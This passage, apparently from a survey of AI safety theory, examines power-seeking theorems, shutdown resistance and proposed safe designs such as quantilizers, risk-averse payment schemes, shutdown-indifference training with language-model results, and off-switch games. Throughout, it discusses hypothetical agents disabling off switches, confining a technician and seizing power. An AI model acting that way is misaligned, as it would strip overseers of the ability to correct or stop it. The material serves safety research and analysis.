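| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
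| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The minimizer always picks the outcome its own utility function ranks lowest, and it survives as often as the maximizer. The random rule ignores its utilities. No setting makes it favour death, so it meets the definition vacuously.

For the satisficer, two arrangements favour survival, four are ties and none favours death. Turner and Tadepalli state in their caption that two-thirds of arrangements strictly favour survival under every rule they tabulate, but this is wrong for the satisficer. With a threshold between 5 and 10, the satisficer would behave like the maximizer, and with a threshold of 0 it would behave like the random rule.

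Another of their rules uses no utilities. Its setting is a whole number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. The rule is 5-retargetable because swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes death to survival. A rule that always selects death is not retargetable, because no permutation of the settings changes the outcome.

Turner and Tadepalli extend the result to any rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the options. The theorem therefore doesn't require maximization, although most of the rules they study still use expected utilities.

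### Retargeting moves and retargeting results

Their larger example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player gets past deadly traps to collect keys, swords and other items. The player has five first moves: up, down, left, right and jump. A rule that picks the move with the highest reward is 4-retargetable from "down" to the other four moves. So is a simple learning algorithm that tries the moves and then sticks with the one that seemed best.

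If every first move except "down" killed the player, most ways of assigning rewards to moves would lead to death, since four of the five moves would be fatal. But most ways of assigning rewards to later states would lead the player down the ladder to safety, because a surviving player can reach more of those states. The theorem covers both cases, so its prediction depends on whether rewards attach to moves or to later states. Turner and Tadepalli find retargetability over moves less concerning, but also less useful in practice.

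Each result is the screen the player sees after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because the player can see other rooms and carry more combinations of items. An agent that maximizes the reward of its final screen therefore leaves the room under most reward functions. If there are 50 times as many screens outside as inside, at least 50 times as many arrangements of the rewards favour leaving as favour staying.

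A learning algorithm must first find the way out. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, explored too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of item rewards could get it to go elsewhere. A better explorer might find a sword a few rooms away. If it stayed behind for a key because keys gave more reward, swapping the two rewards would make it leave for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because developers want systems they can point at many different tasks. If so, the tendency grows with general capability, whether or not the algorithm handles probabilities as a Bayesian would.

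### Counting goals and predicting behaviour

An agent can tend to survive without trying to, as Pac-Man does under the random rule, where it picks its ending by lottery and usually survives. The averages in the table are all 2/3 because two of the three endings involve survival, and each of these four rules reaches every ending equally often over the six arrangements.

To find out whether an agent is pursuing something, we have to hold its goal fixed and change its surroundings. Suppose Pac-Man has three possible endings, two of which he survives, and we add ten new ways to die. The random agent's chance of survival falls from 2/3 to 2/13, while a maximizer that likes the cherry best still goes for the cherry. But if we average over every way of assigning thirteen different utilities to the endings, maximizers also survive only 2/13 of the time. That average depends on how finely someone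 chose to divide the list of endings.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to Turner and colleagues' use of these theorems. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave once it enters. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. If AI systems really would go, developers have an easy way to remove the danger. But a sophisticated agent might instead notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and treat them as one, in which case the number of states is also a poor guide to what an agent would do about shutdown.

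A defender of the theorems can accept the second answer and count only outcomes that matter to the agent's goal. Dreamland would not help the delivery robot, because its parcel would never arrive, so Dreamland is not an easy fix for an agent with a goal like that. But this reply relies on examining one particular goal, as the two-premise argument about the robot and the technician did, and counting permutations does not support it.

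Counting permutations also doesn't give the probability that a trained system will seek power. If training gave death the utility of 10 in 90% of cases, 90% of trained maximizers would choose death, even though four of the six arrangements favour survival. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be likelier than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turner is less careful in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), where he writes that his theorems suggest that, since most goals conflict with ours, an agent "would very probably resist correction". That conclusion needs a further premise about which goals training produces.

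Thorstad illustrates the point with a choice between helping an old lady cross the street and robbing her. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most permutations of his values favour a crime, but that doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

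Permutations are more informative where training has left a goal open. If a system never had a chance to avoid shutdown during training, its good record fits both goals that rank shutdown high and goals that rank it low, and we may have little reason to expect one kind over the other. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that theorists also have results for learned goals, under assumptions about which goals are compatible with training. It leaves open whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable, and notes that Turner himself has argued that trained policies don't optimize reward. Thorstad expects broad training to leave less room for surprising goals, much as it does in people. The disagreement is about what training does, and the theorems don't model training in enough detail to settle it.

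### Power as a larger set of prospects

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) looks for a more general result in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly in reply to *What power seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney assumes that agents maximize expected utility, although he is sceptical of the coherence arguments for expecting them to. His agents move through a finite decision tree and can have any utility function over the final outcomes, whereas Turner's agents care about a sum of rewards over time.

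Tarsney represents our ignorance of an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. The draw treats all outcomes alike and rules out no region of possible utility functions, but it gives zero probability to an agent that is indifferent among all outcomes. At each position in the tree, the agent has a set of available lotteries, the probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about from there. An agent has more power when this set is larger, and Tarsney defines "larger" in four ways.

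| Position X gives more power than position Y if | A random agent choosing between them |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others besides | is more likely to choose X |
| Y's lotteries lie strictly inside X's set, so that X extends them in every direction | chooses X with probability 1 |
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others besides, once we relabel the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose X |
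| Y's lotteries lie strictly inside X's set once we relabel the outcomes | is more likely to choose X |

The second result holds because X extends Y's set of lotteries in every direction. Starting from the best lottery that Y offers, an agent that chooses X can shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and so get a better lottery than any in Y. This argument assumes much less than expected-utility maximization. It works for any agent that ranks lotteries consistently, always prefers such shifts and sticks to its plans, provided that Y's set contains a best lottery. It doesn't work for the worst-case planner, which considers only the worst possible outcome and so doesn't always prefer such shifts.

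Survival is a typical example of gaining power. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery, which is whatever happens without it. A surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Money and computing power may extend the set of lotteries available to an agent in every direction, in which case the agent will risk a bad outcome to get them if the risk is small enough.

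Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict choices in this way. In an example with three outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. Another lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 3/5, leaving the other two at 1/5 each. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the other two will rule out the bad one, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 4/5. An agent that likes only one outcome will raise the probability of that one, which gives it 3/5 instead of 1/2. Tarsney's assumptions don't determine which kind of agent is more common, so neither position counts as more powerful.

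Prediction becomes easier if an agent can get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No expected-utility maximizer prefers anything to absolute power. Expected utility also changes smoothly as the set of lotteries changes, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. A superhuman agent with a good chance of getting it will probably be tempted unless it already expects to do very well or has a lot to lose by failing. The results predict much less in a world of many strong rivals, where no agent can hope to get close to absolute power.

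They also don't show that the agent would take power away from people. For example, if everyone in a group of friends would go along with whatever pizza anyone suggested, each would have absolute power over the toppings. Tarsney expects agents to gain power partly at others' expense when they want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves the formal question open.

A deeper problem with applying the results is that real outcomes include how the agent got there. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow calls a decision "grand world" if no outcome can follow from two different choices. In such a decision, no position offers all the lotteries of another, so the first two rows of the table never apply. For example, if an agent wants its parcel to arrive without anyone having been locked in a cupboard, seizing power puts that outcome permanently out of reach.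 Tarsney accepts that an aversion to seeking power could outweigh the usefulness of power, but replies that an agent whose preferences we know nothing about is just as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake.

### Random desires

Gallow finds much less support for Bostrom's claim that most goals share the same instrumental goals. His agent also maximizes expected utility, but its desires are random. How much it likes one possible world is independent of how much it likes any other, and is distributed symmetrically around an average that is the same for every world. Given any two options, such as a plan to take over the world and a plan to garden, the agent is equally likely to prefer either.

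With $n \geq 3$ options, each has at least a $1/2^{n-1}$ chance of coming first, but the chances need not be equal. If the desires follow a normal distribution, the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In Gallow's illustration with three options, the probabilities are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He doubts that this bias favours Bostrom's list, since it is hard to predict what a smarter version of oneself would do.

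Gallow also finds a bias toward keeping one's desires. In his example, an agent that changes its desires will end up with prize $a$, while one that keeps them can choose between $a$ and $b$. It cares about the whole history, so there are three different worlds, two of which it can reach only by keeping its desires. If its liking for each world comes from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times out of three, for the same reason that Pac-Man usually survives. (In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.)

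The remaining bias is toward choices that lead to more choices. Suppose an agent sees ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. An agent that looks ahead takes the first prize only if it likes that one best, which has a probability of 1/10. But this bias can lead an agent to risk its survival. In another of Gallow's examples, the bias favours playing Russian roulette over a safe option that ends the game, because an agent that survives the roulette gets the same two options again. Gallow adds that a world without people might present an agent with fewer decisions, because other agents tend to force decisions on it.

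A commenter on an earlier draft of Gallow's paper argued that most agents with random goals would gain power early and use it later. Gallow answered that plans that begin by gaining power are more numerous but also less predictable, which creates two opposing biases, and he didn't know which was stronger. The commenter replied that the useful test is which first steps the best plans share, not how whole plans compare. In any pair of million-step plans, each may be equally likely to be the better one, even if nearly all of the best plans begin by improving the agent's technology. To set both biases aside, the commenter proposed a fully predictable world in which better technology makes each later action stronger but doesn't add any actions.

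Another commenter questioned the assumption that the desires are independent, which a small example shows can greatly affect the result. Suppose an agent wants to be at a random point on a road 100 metres long, and the closer it gets the better. It can stop at three points either way: 49, 50 or 51 metres on foot, or 40, 50 or 60 by bicycle. The bicycle gets the agent closer to its goal for 89% of the possible goals. If the agent's liking for each stopping point were independent of the others, each option would be equally likely to be the better one. For most goals that people would give an AI, missing by a little is better than missing by a lot, so Gallow's model probably understates how useful tools and resources are. The model is still a fair criticism of anyone who expects a disaster merely because the agent's goals are random.

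### From useful to catastrophic

Something can be useful to an agent without the agent trying to get it. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

- *Goal realization:* some things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed.
- *Goal pursuit:* a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit:* they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

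Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he works to earn some. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The case for catastrophe requires the third claim, and he thinks the theorems support something closer to the first. Even the step from the first claim to the second usually assumes that AI systems have goals and optimize them, much as expected-utility maximizers do. Thorstad notes that this assumption may be false, but he bases his argument on other grounds.

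He also objects that avoiding shutdown explains why people might fail to stop an AI that was already disempowering them, but not why the AI would start. The two-premise argument is a partial answer, since a robot with a harmless errand can come into conflict with people just because they want to switch it off. Whether the conflict would go as far as disempowering everyone depends on what else the robot cares about.

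Thorstad is fairly optimistic about moral learning in AI. He asked GPT-4o, a language model he describes as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused his suggestion of giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. He thinks even imperfect moral learning would be enough for a superintelligence to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity. But as Turner notes in his dissertation, an AI may know what people want without acting on it, so GPT-4o's answer is better evidence that it knows the right thing to say than of what it would do with real power.

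Thorstad's third claim is also stronger than the case for worry requires. It covers a wide range of agents, but one sufficiently capable agent could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough reason to worry. If only one advanced system in a hundred would go that far, catastrophic goal pursuit would be false as Thorstad states it, but a thousand different systems in use would still include about ten that people would have to stop.

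## Designs that limit or abandon maximization

Even if only one in a hundred advanced systems would disempower people, developers would want designs that lower that fraction. Some proposals keep the expected-utility maximizer but give it a safer utility function, while others change how the agent chooses. Only the second kind should help if the danger comes from maximization itself.

### Scoring actions as well as results

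In most arguments for danger, the utility function scores only results, such as parcels delivered or paperclips made. A utility function can also score actions, as Shah's did for the twitching robot, and a designer can use this to build something useful.

The designers of a trading program could start from a reference policy that always makes the most profitable trade it can find. They then give the program a utility of 1 for copying that policy when the trade is legal, 1 for making no trade when it isn't, and 0 for anything else. The program is an expected-utility maximizer, and it makes the same trades as the reference policy except the illegal ones. It won't make an illegal trade, however profitable, because its utility function doesn't count profit.

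The program also evaluates only its own current action. A program designed to minimize illegal trades worldwide might break into a rival's computers to prevent some.

A penalty for certain actions is a weaker version of the same idea. Suppose the delivery robot values a delivery at 1 and loses 0.05 for touching its off switch. Normally, disabling the switch raises its chance of delivering from 0.99 to 1, which isn't worth the penalty. If it sees the technician coming to switch it off, disabling the switch raises that chance from 0 to 1, and the gain outweighs the penalty. A penalty above 1 would deter the robot in both cases, but it wouldn't stop the robot from locking the technician in a storeroom, which the designers would also have to anticipate.

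The usual objection to such designs is that they are less competitive. A trading firm learns its profit every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal, so training on results alone is faster. Developers could train one system purely for results and then train a second to imitate it without the forbidden actions. This requires two training runs, and it doesn't help if the first system is already dangerous.

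Omohundro's argument that agents guard their goals suggests that a system able to rewrite itself would keep its constraints. The trading program, for example, would gain nothing by its present standards from becoming a criminal. But those standards don't rule out creating another program that is one. If the reference policy would build an unconstrained successor because that was profitable, and no law forbade it, the trading program would do the same.

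### Paying a risk-averse AI

An agent that values each extra unit of resources less than the last will find a gamble on taking over the world less attractive. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research group Forethought, recommends training AIs to value money and computing power this way, and then paying them to cooperate.

Suppose two fully Bayesian AIs each assign a 50% probability to succeeding if they try to seize all resources, and each would get nothing if it failed. The first AI's utility is linear in its share of resources, so it will cooperate only if guaranteed more than half. The second AI's utility is the square root of its share, so the attempt has an expected utility of 0.5. A guaranteed quarter has the same utility, $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$, so the second AI will cooperate for any guaranteed share above a quarter.

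A quarter of everything is still an absurd price, and it assumes that the AI trusts people to pay. If it sees only a 51% chance that they will, the square-root agent wants 96%. Forethought therefore recommends a utility function with a ceiling,

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w},$$

where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars and $\alpha$ sets how risk-averse it is. However much the AI seizes, its utility stays below 1. Let $p$ be its chance of a successful takeover and $t$ the chance that people pay the promised sum $x$. If it gets nothing otherwise, it prefers to cooperate whenever $t(1-e^{-\alpha x})$ is at least $p$, which means

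$$x \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{t}{t-p}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, $p = 0.5$ and $t = 0.51$, a payment of $394 is enough. Spread over time, that is about 10 cents a day. If the AI assigns payment a 90% probability, $82 is enough.

This kind of risk aversion also doesn't fade as the AI gets richer. An agent whose utility is the square root of its wealth prefers a sure $40 to a 50% chance of $100 when it has nothing, but prefers the gamble once it has $1,000. An agent with Forethought's function makes the same choice at any level of wealth.

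Developers wouldn't have to set $\alpha$ exactly. If $\alpha$ were 10,000 times smaller, the price would be about $3.9 million, which could still be worth paying for a superintelligent worker. But if $\alpha$ were ten times larger, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

Forethought argues that a risk-averse AI could still be a good employee, since most hedge-fund traders are risk-averse about their own money and funds design bonuses to make them bolder with the fund's. The AI's preferences also satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so even if it came to think it silly to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe, it would have no inconsistency to repair. An agent with this utility function that rejects a gamble once will also reject any number of independent repeats.

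It is less clear whether training can produce such an agent. Developers can train an AI on gambles below $1,000 and test it on gambles of up to $100,000, but they can't safely test it with a real chance to take over the world. Forethought reports that in early experiments with language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes.

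The utility function also creates a danger, because it flattens out for gains but falls steeply for losses. An outcome as bad as losing $2,000 from a starting point of zero has a utility of about −485 million, so a one-in-100-million chance of it lowers the agent's expected utility by nearly 5, more than any gain could make up for. Forethought acknowledges that a risk-averse AI whose only goal was human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of something worse. It advises companies not to combine risk aversion with that goal.

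Risk aversion doesn't help when the harmful action is the safe one for the agent. If $p$ is as large as $t$, no payment is enough. The Bayesian delivery robot also disables its switch every morning as insurance, and a more risk-averse robot would want that insurance more.

### Choosing well without choosing the best

In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that looks for a good action, not necessarily the best one. It starts from a base distribution, such as the probability that a human doing the same job would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the top ones that together account for a fraction $q$ of the base probability. Then it picks one at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

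Suppose human couriers choose among three plans, and the delivery robot uses them as its base distribution with $q = 0.1$.

| Plan | Human couriers choose it | Chance of delivery | Maximizer chooses it | Quantilizer chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the switch, then deliver | 1 time in 1,000,000 | 1 | always | 1 time in 100,000 |
| Take the service lift | 10% of the time | 0.95 | never | almost always |
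| Take the usual route | the rest of the time | 0.90 | never | never |

Keeping the top tenth of the probability and scaling it up to 1 multiplies each surviving action's probability by ten. In general,

$$P_{\text{quantilizer}}(a) \le \frac{P_{\text{base}}(a)}{q},$$

so sampling from the top 10% can raise a one-in-a-million action to at most one in 100,000. Average harm has the same limit. If human couriers do $1 of damage per trip, the quantilizer does at most $10. The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful, which is the great advantage over a list of forbidden ones.

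The bound is weak in several ways, though. Over 100,000 deliveries, the robot has a 63% chance of disabling its switch at least once, compared with about 10% for a human. If it quantilizes each step of a ten-step plan separately, the plan's probability can grow tenfold at each step, or ten-billion-fold overall. It can avoid this by ranking whole plans, but then it selects from the top tenth only once. The bound also depends on how safely the people in the base distribution act. A quantilizer modelled on programmers who often build maximizers could often build one too.

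Competitiveness is a harder problem. To find a plan that only one person in a billion would try, $q$ has to be about one in a billion. The cap on the probability of a one-in-a-million action is then above 1, so it has no effect. A defender can reply that many jobs need only a very good human performance. For those jobs, no other rule with the same cap on every action gets more expected utility, because the quantilizer already gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows.

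### No preference about when to stop

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is one possible course of the agent's operation, and its length is how long the agent runs before shutdown. The agent might prefer the trajectory with more paperclips when two are equally long, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however many paperclips either contains. This removes its preferences about when it gets switched off and leaves most of its goals alone. The remaining preferences are incomplete, but an agent that sticks to its plans can still avoid exploitation.

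Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent with no preference between two options picks at random. But real choices rarely determine when shutdown will happen. They only change the odds, so the agent need not choose at random whether to resist shutdown. The following example illustrates this with an agent that wants paperclips.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an early shutdown | 0.9 | 0.1 |
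| Paperclips if shutdown is early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown is late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares the options separately for each possible shutdown time. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip than resisting, whether shutdown comes early or late, so the agent allows it. This assumes, plausibly, that an agent with no preference among several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, someone who is equally happy with every ice-cream flavour on a prize wheel won't bribe the seller to bias it.

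With some further conditions, Thornley derives a complete rule in which the agent adds up its expected utility at each length and ignores how likely each length is. If paperclips count equally at both lengths, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. The agent acts like an expected-utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down.

The argument relies on one part of Bayesian rationality to offset another. Thornley expects a competent agent to give every length some probability under every action, because an agent that updates by Bayes' rule can never revise a probability of zero. An agent that gave some lengths zero probability could see resisting and allowing shutdown as a choice between different lengths, and pick at random.

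The rule does not cover every case. An agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the off switch because that is the most convenient site. It might also treat its own successful resistance as evidence that it is powerful. If it expects 10 paperclips when its resistance delays shutdown, resisting scores 10 and allowing shutdown scores 4. Thornley replies that surviving after very little resistance would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would put almost no effort into resisting and almost always fail.

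Self-modification raises a similar worry, because the agent could build helpers that do resist shutdown. Thornley points out that exact copies would share the agent's indifference, and that the agent would face its own alignment problem if it tried to change a copy's preferences without damaging its abilities. One participant in the online discussion of the experiments concedes that the design guarantees nothing here, but adds that the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing.

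### Training indifference

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward for training this behaviour and tried it on simple agents. The agent goes through the same task many times without remembering which lengths it chose before. On run $i$, it gets

$$\lambda^{\,n-(i-1)/k}\cdot\frac{c}{m},$$

where $c$ is its score on the task, $m$ is the best possible score for the length it chose, $n$ is how often it has already chosen that length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the short one four times in a row. A fifth short run multiplies its score by 0.81, while a long run would multiply it by 1.23. An agent that can't remember its choices does best by choosing a length at random and then doing the task as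 well as that length allows.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* to language models and to neural networks that collect coins in small grid worlds. Their first version, in April, reported near-maximum indifference for a language model. They later found that the order of the answer options had partly caused such results, and in October they replaced those results with new experiments.

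In the updated *Towards shutdownable agents*, networks trained in the usual way always picked the same length in a given grid world, so they scored 0 for indifference. Networks trained with the new reward scored about 0.75, where 1 is an even split between two lengths. In unfamiliar grids, they also collected 11% or 17% more of the coins available at their chosen length, depending on the learning algorithm. The randomness in their choices may have kept them from memorizing their training grids.

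The team then trained four language models on 2,048 written choices about when to be shut down and how well to do a task, and tested whether the models would accept lower scores to influence shutdown, which the training hadn't covered. In one question, a model summarizing a legal case has a 65% chance of early shutdown and would score 3 if shut down early and 9 otherwise. It can cut the chance to 25% by writing a script, which takes time and lowers both scores by 2. The expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5, so a maximizer writes the script and an indifferent model doesn't. A second test used only small gains in expected score.

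| Model | Paid, after ordinary training | Paid, after the new training | Paid for small gains, ordinary | Paid for small gains, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The training did more than make the models erratic, since they still influenced shutdown 95% to 100% of the time when doing so improved the score at one length and lowered it at neither. Random noise also can't explain rates below 50%. But a model that fully met Thornley's condition would never give up score to influence shutdown, and on the main test all four still did so about two-thirds of the time or more. They were also answering written questions, with no real shutdown to avoid.

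Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the training imposes a high safety tax, meaning performance lost in return for safety. In his grid world, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins, while an indifferent one presses it half the time. Both get a perfect score on the experiments' measure of usefulness, because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. If the short game offered 1 coin and the long one 100, the indifferent agent would average 50.5 coins instead of the ordinary agent's 100.

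Thornley replies that deployed agents mostly face uncertain shutdown times, and there the agent can still plan ahead. Suppose it can get its user $1 now, or $3 later if it is still running. It adds each option's payoff under early shutdown to its payoff under late shutdown, getting 1 + 1 = 2 for the first and 0 + 3 = 3 for the second, so it waits. It won't give up anything to keep itself running, but people who want it to run longer can usually arrange that. The design still makes agents less useful in some cases. A delivery robot, for example, won't spend a minute charging its battery unless its designers treat a flat battery as something other than shutdown. *Towards shutdownable agents* leaves tests of usefulness in the ordinary sense to future work.

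Thorstad also suspects the tax may be unnecessary. His dog prefers to eat what it finds on a walk, but once he tells it to drop the food, it prefers to drop it. An AI that cared about human wishes might likewise prefer to shut down when asked. Thornley's design, however, is meant for an AI that turns out not to care about those wishes.

### A free way to remove the switch

Suppose staying on would help each of these agents with its goal, and each finds a way to disable its off switch that is certain to work and has no drawbacks.

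| Design | Maximizes expected utility | Disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Utility that forbids certain actions | yes | no, if its designers forbade this one |
| Risk-averse about resources | yes | yes |
| Quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ | no | at most ten times as often as people would |
| Indifferent to the length of its life | only by ignoring how likely each length is | perhaps, since nothing tips the balance |

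The first two agents both maximize expected utility and do opposite things, so maximization alone doesn't make an agent disable the switch. Abandoning maximization doesn't make an agent safe either. If half of all couriers disabled the switch, the quantilizer would do it every time. Its decision rule limits how far it can stray from people's behaviour, but its safety depends mostly on how those people behave.

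The other designs that protect the off switch rely more on limiting what the agent's goal covers. The trading program's utility leaves out profit from illegal trades, and Thornley's agent leaves out the chance of a longer life, so neither has an ordinary maximizer's incentive to pursue what it leaves out. Thornley's agent can therefore have almost any other goal and still accept shutdown, although it could harm people while it runs. The risk-averse agent's goal still includes everything it could seize, so its safety depends on the exact shape of its utility function and on takeover being a gamble. Thornley's agent would not disable the switch if doing so meant losing even one paperclip, whereas the risk-averse agent would accept that loss whenever staying on was worth more.

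## Bayesian systems designed to be safe

Bayesian reasoning can also make a system safe. In the off-switch game, a robot lets people stop it because it maximizes expected utility and isn't sure what they want. Scientist AI, a system still under development, would use Bayesian reasoning to make predictions and have no utility function. If either idea works, Bayesian rationality isn't sufficient to make a system dangerous. Both ideas depend on the system's beliefs being roughly right, and the safety of Scientist AI also depends on how people use its predictions.

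### Deferring to a human

The delivery robot that hid from the technician had a fixed goal, so the technician was only an obstacle to it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to maximize a human's utility without knowing exactly what the human values. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human. It can act immediately, bypassing its off switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer, which means proposing the action and giving the human a chance to switch it off.

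Suppose the robot thinks the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8. Acting immediately is worth 1 on average. If the robot defers to a human who judges correctly, the human allows the action when it is worth +10 and switches the robot off, which is worth 0, when the action is worth −8. Deferring is therefore worth 5 on average, so a robot that maximizes expected utility does not disable its off switch.

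In general, let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human lets an action of value $U$ go ahead. The robot's incentive to defer is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}.$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always judges correctly, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The human's decision is free information about $U$, and free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that uses it properly.

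Human mistakes weaken the incentive. In the table, a mistake means stopping a good action or allowing a bad one.

| What the robot believes | How the human decides | Act | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 or −8, equally likely | always correctly | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| +10 or −8, equally likely | wrongly 10% of the time | 1 | 0 | 4.1 |
| +10 or −8, equally likely | by tossing a coin | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
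| certainly +10 | always correctly | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| certainly +10 | wrongly 10% of the time | 10 | 0 | 9 |

A robot that is certain its action is worth +10 loses 1 on average by deferring to a human who wrongly stops it 10% of the time, so it has no incentive to defer. With the same human, it prefers to act whenever it is more than about 88% sure of +10.

The robot should sometimes ignore the human. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

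Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants is also less useful. This loss grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from.

### Learning enough to stop deferring

In this model, the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide what to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organization, calls the general form of this objection the problem of fully updated deference.

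Suppose the robot can disable its off switch and then watch the human until it knows whether the action is worth +10 or −8, which are equally likely. It will act only if the action is worth +10, so this plan is worth 5 minus any value lost by watching. Deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 4.1, so the robot will disable its switch if watching loses less than 0.9. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to learn from people, but it has a reason to obey them only while obeying is the best way to learn.

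If the robot learns the right lesson, the human also does better than if the robot had deferred, so the objection seems to have little force. It matters when the robot is learning about the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. The AI has a reason to study people's taste in colours, but nothing it could learn about colours would make it give up on paperclips, so it has no reason to listen when people try to stop it from making them.

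*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an ordinary programming error could have the same effect. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both figures are above 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human says or it learns. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than the game's highest possible reward of 2.

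An off switch doesn't help if the faulty robot decides whether to obey it, because the robot calculates that carrying on is better. If the programmers hard-code obedience, the human can ask for the safe action and order a shutdown whenever the robot does something else, which gives an average of 0.9. But this fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works.

Carey adds that a mistaken prior would cause the same problem. In the off-switch game, suppose the action is really worth −8, but the robot's prior allows only +10 and +2, equally likely. This robot is as Bayesian as the one that deferred, but it expects 6 from acting and 5.4 from deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time, so it acts. If it saw the human reach for the switch, it would conclude that the human was making a mistake, because its prior rules out negative values.

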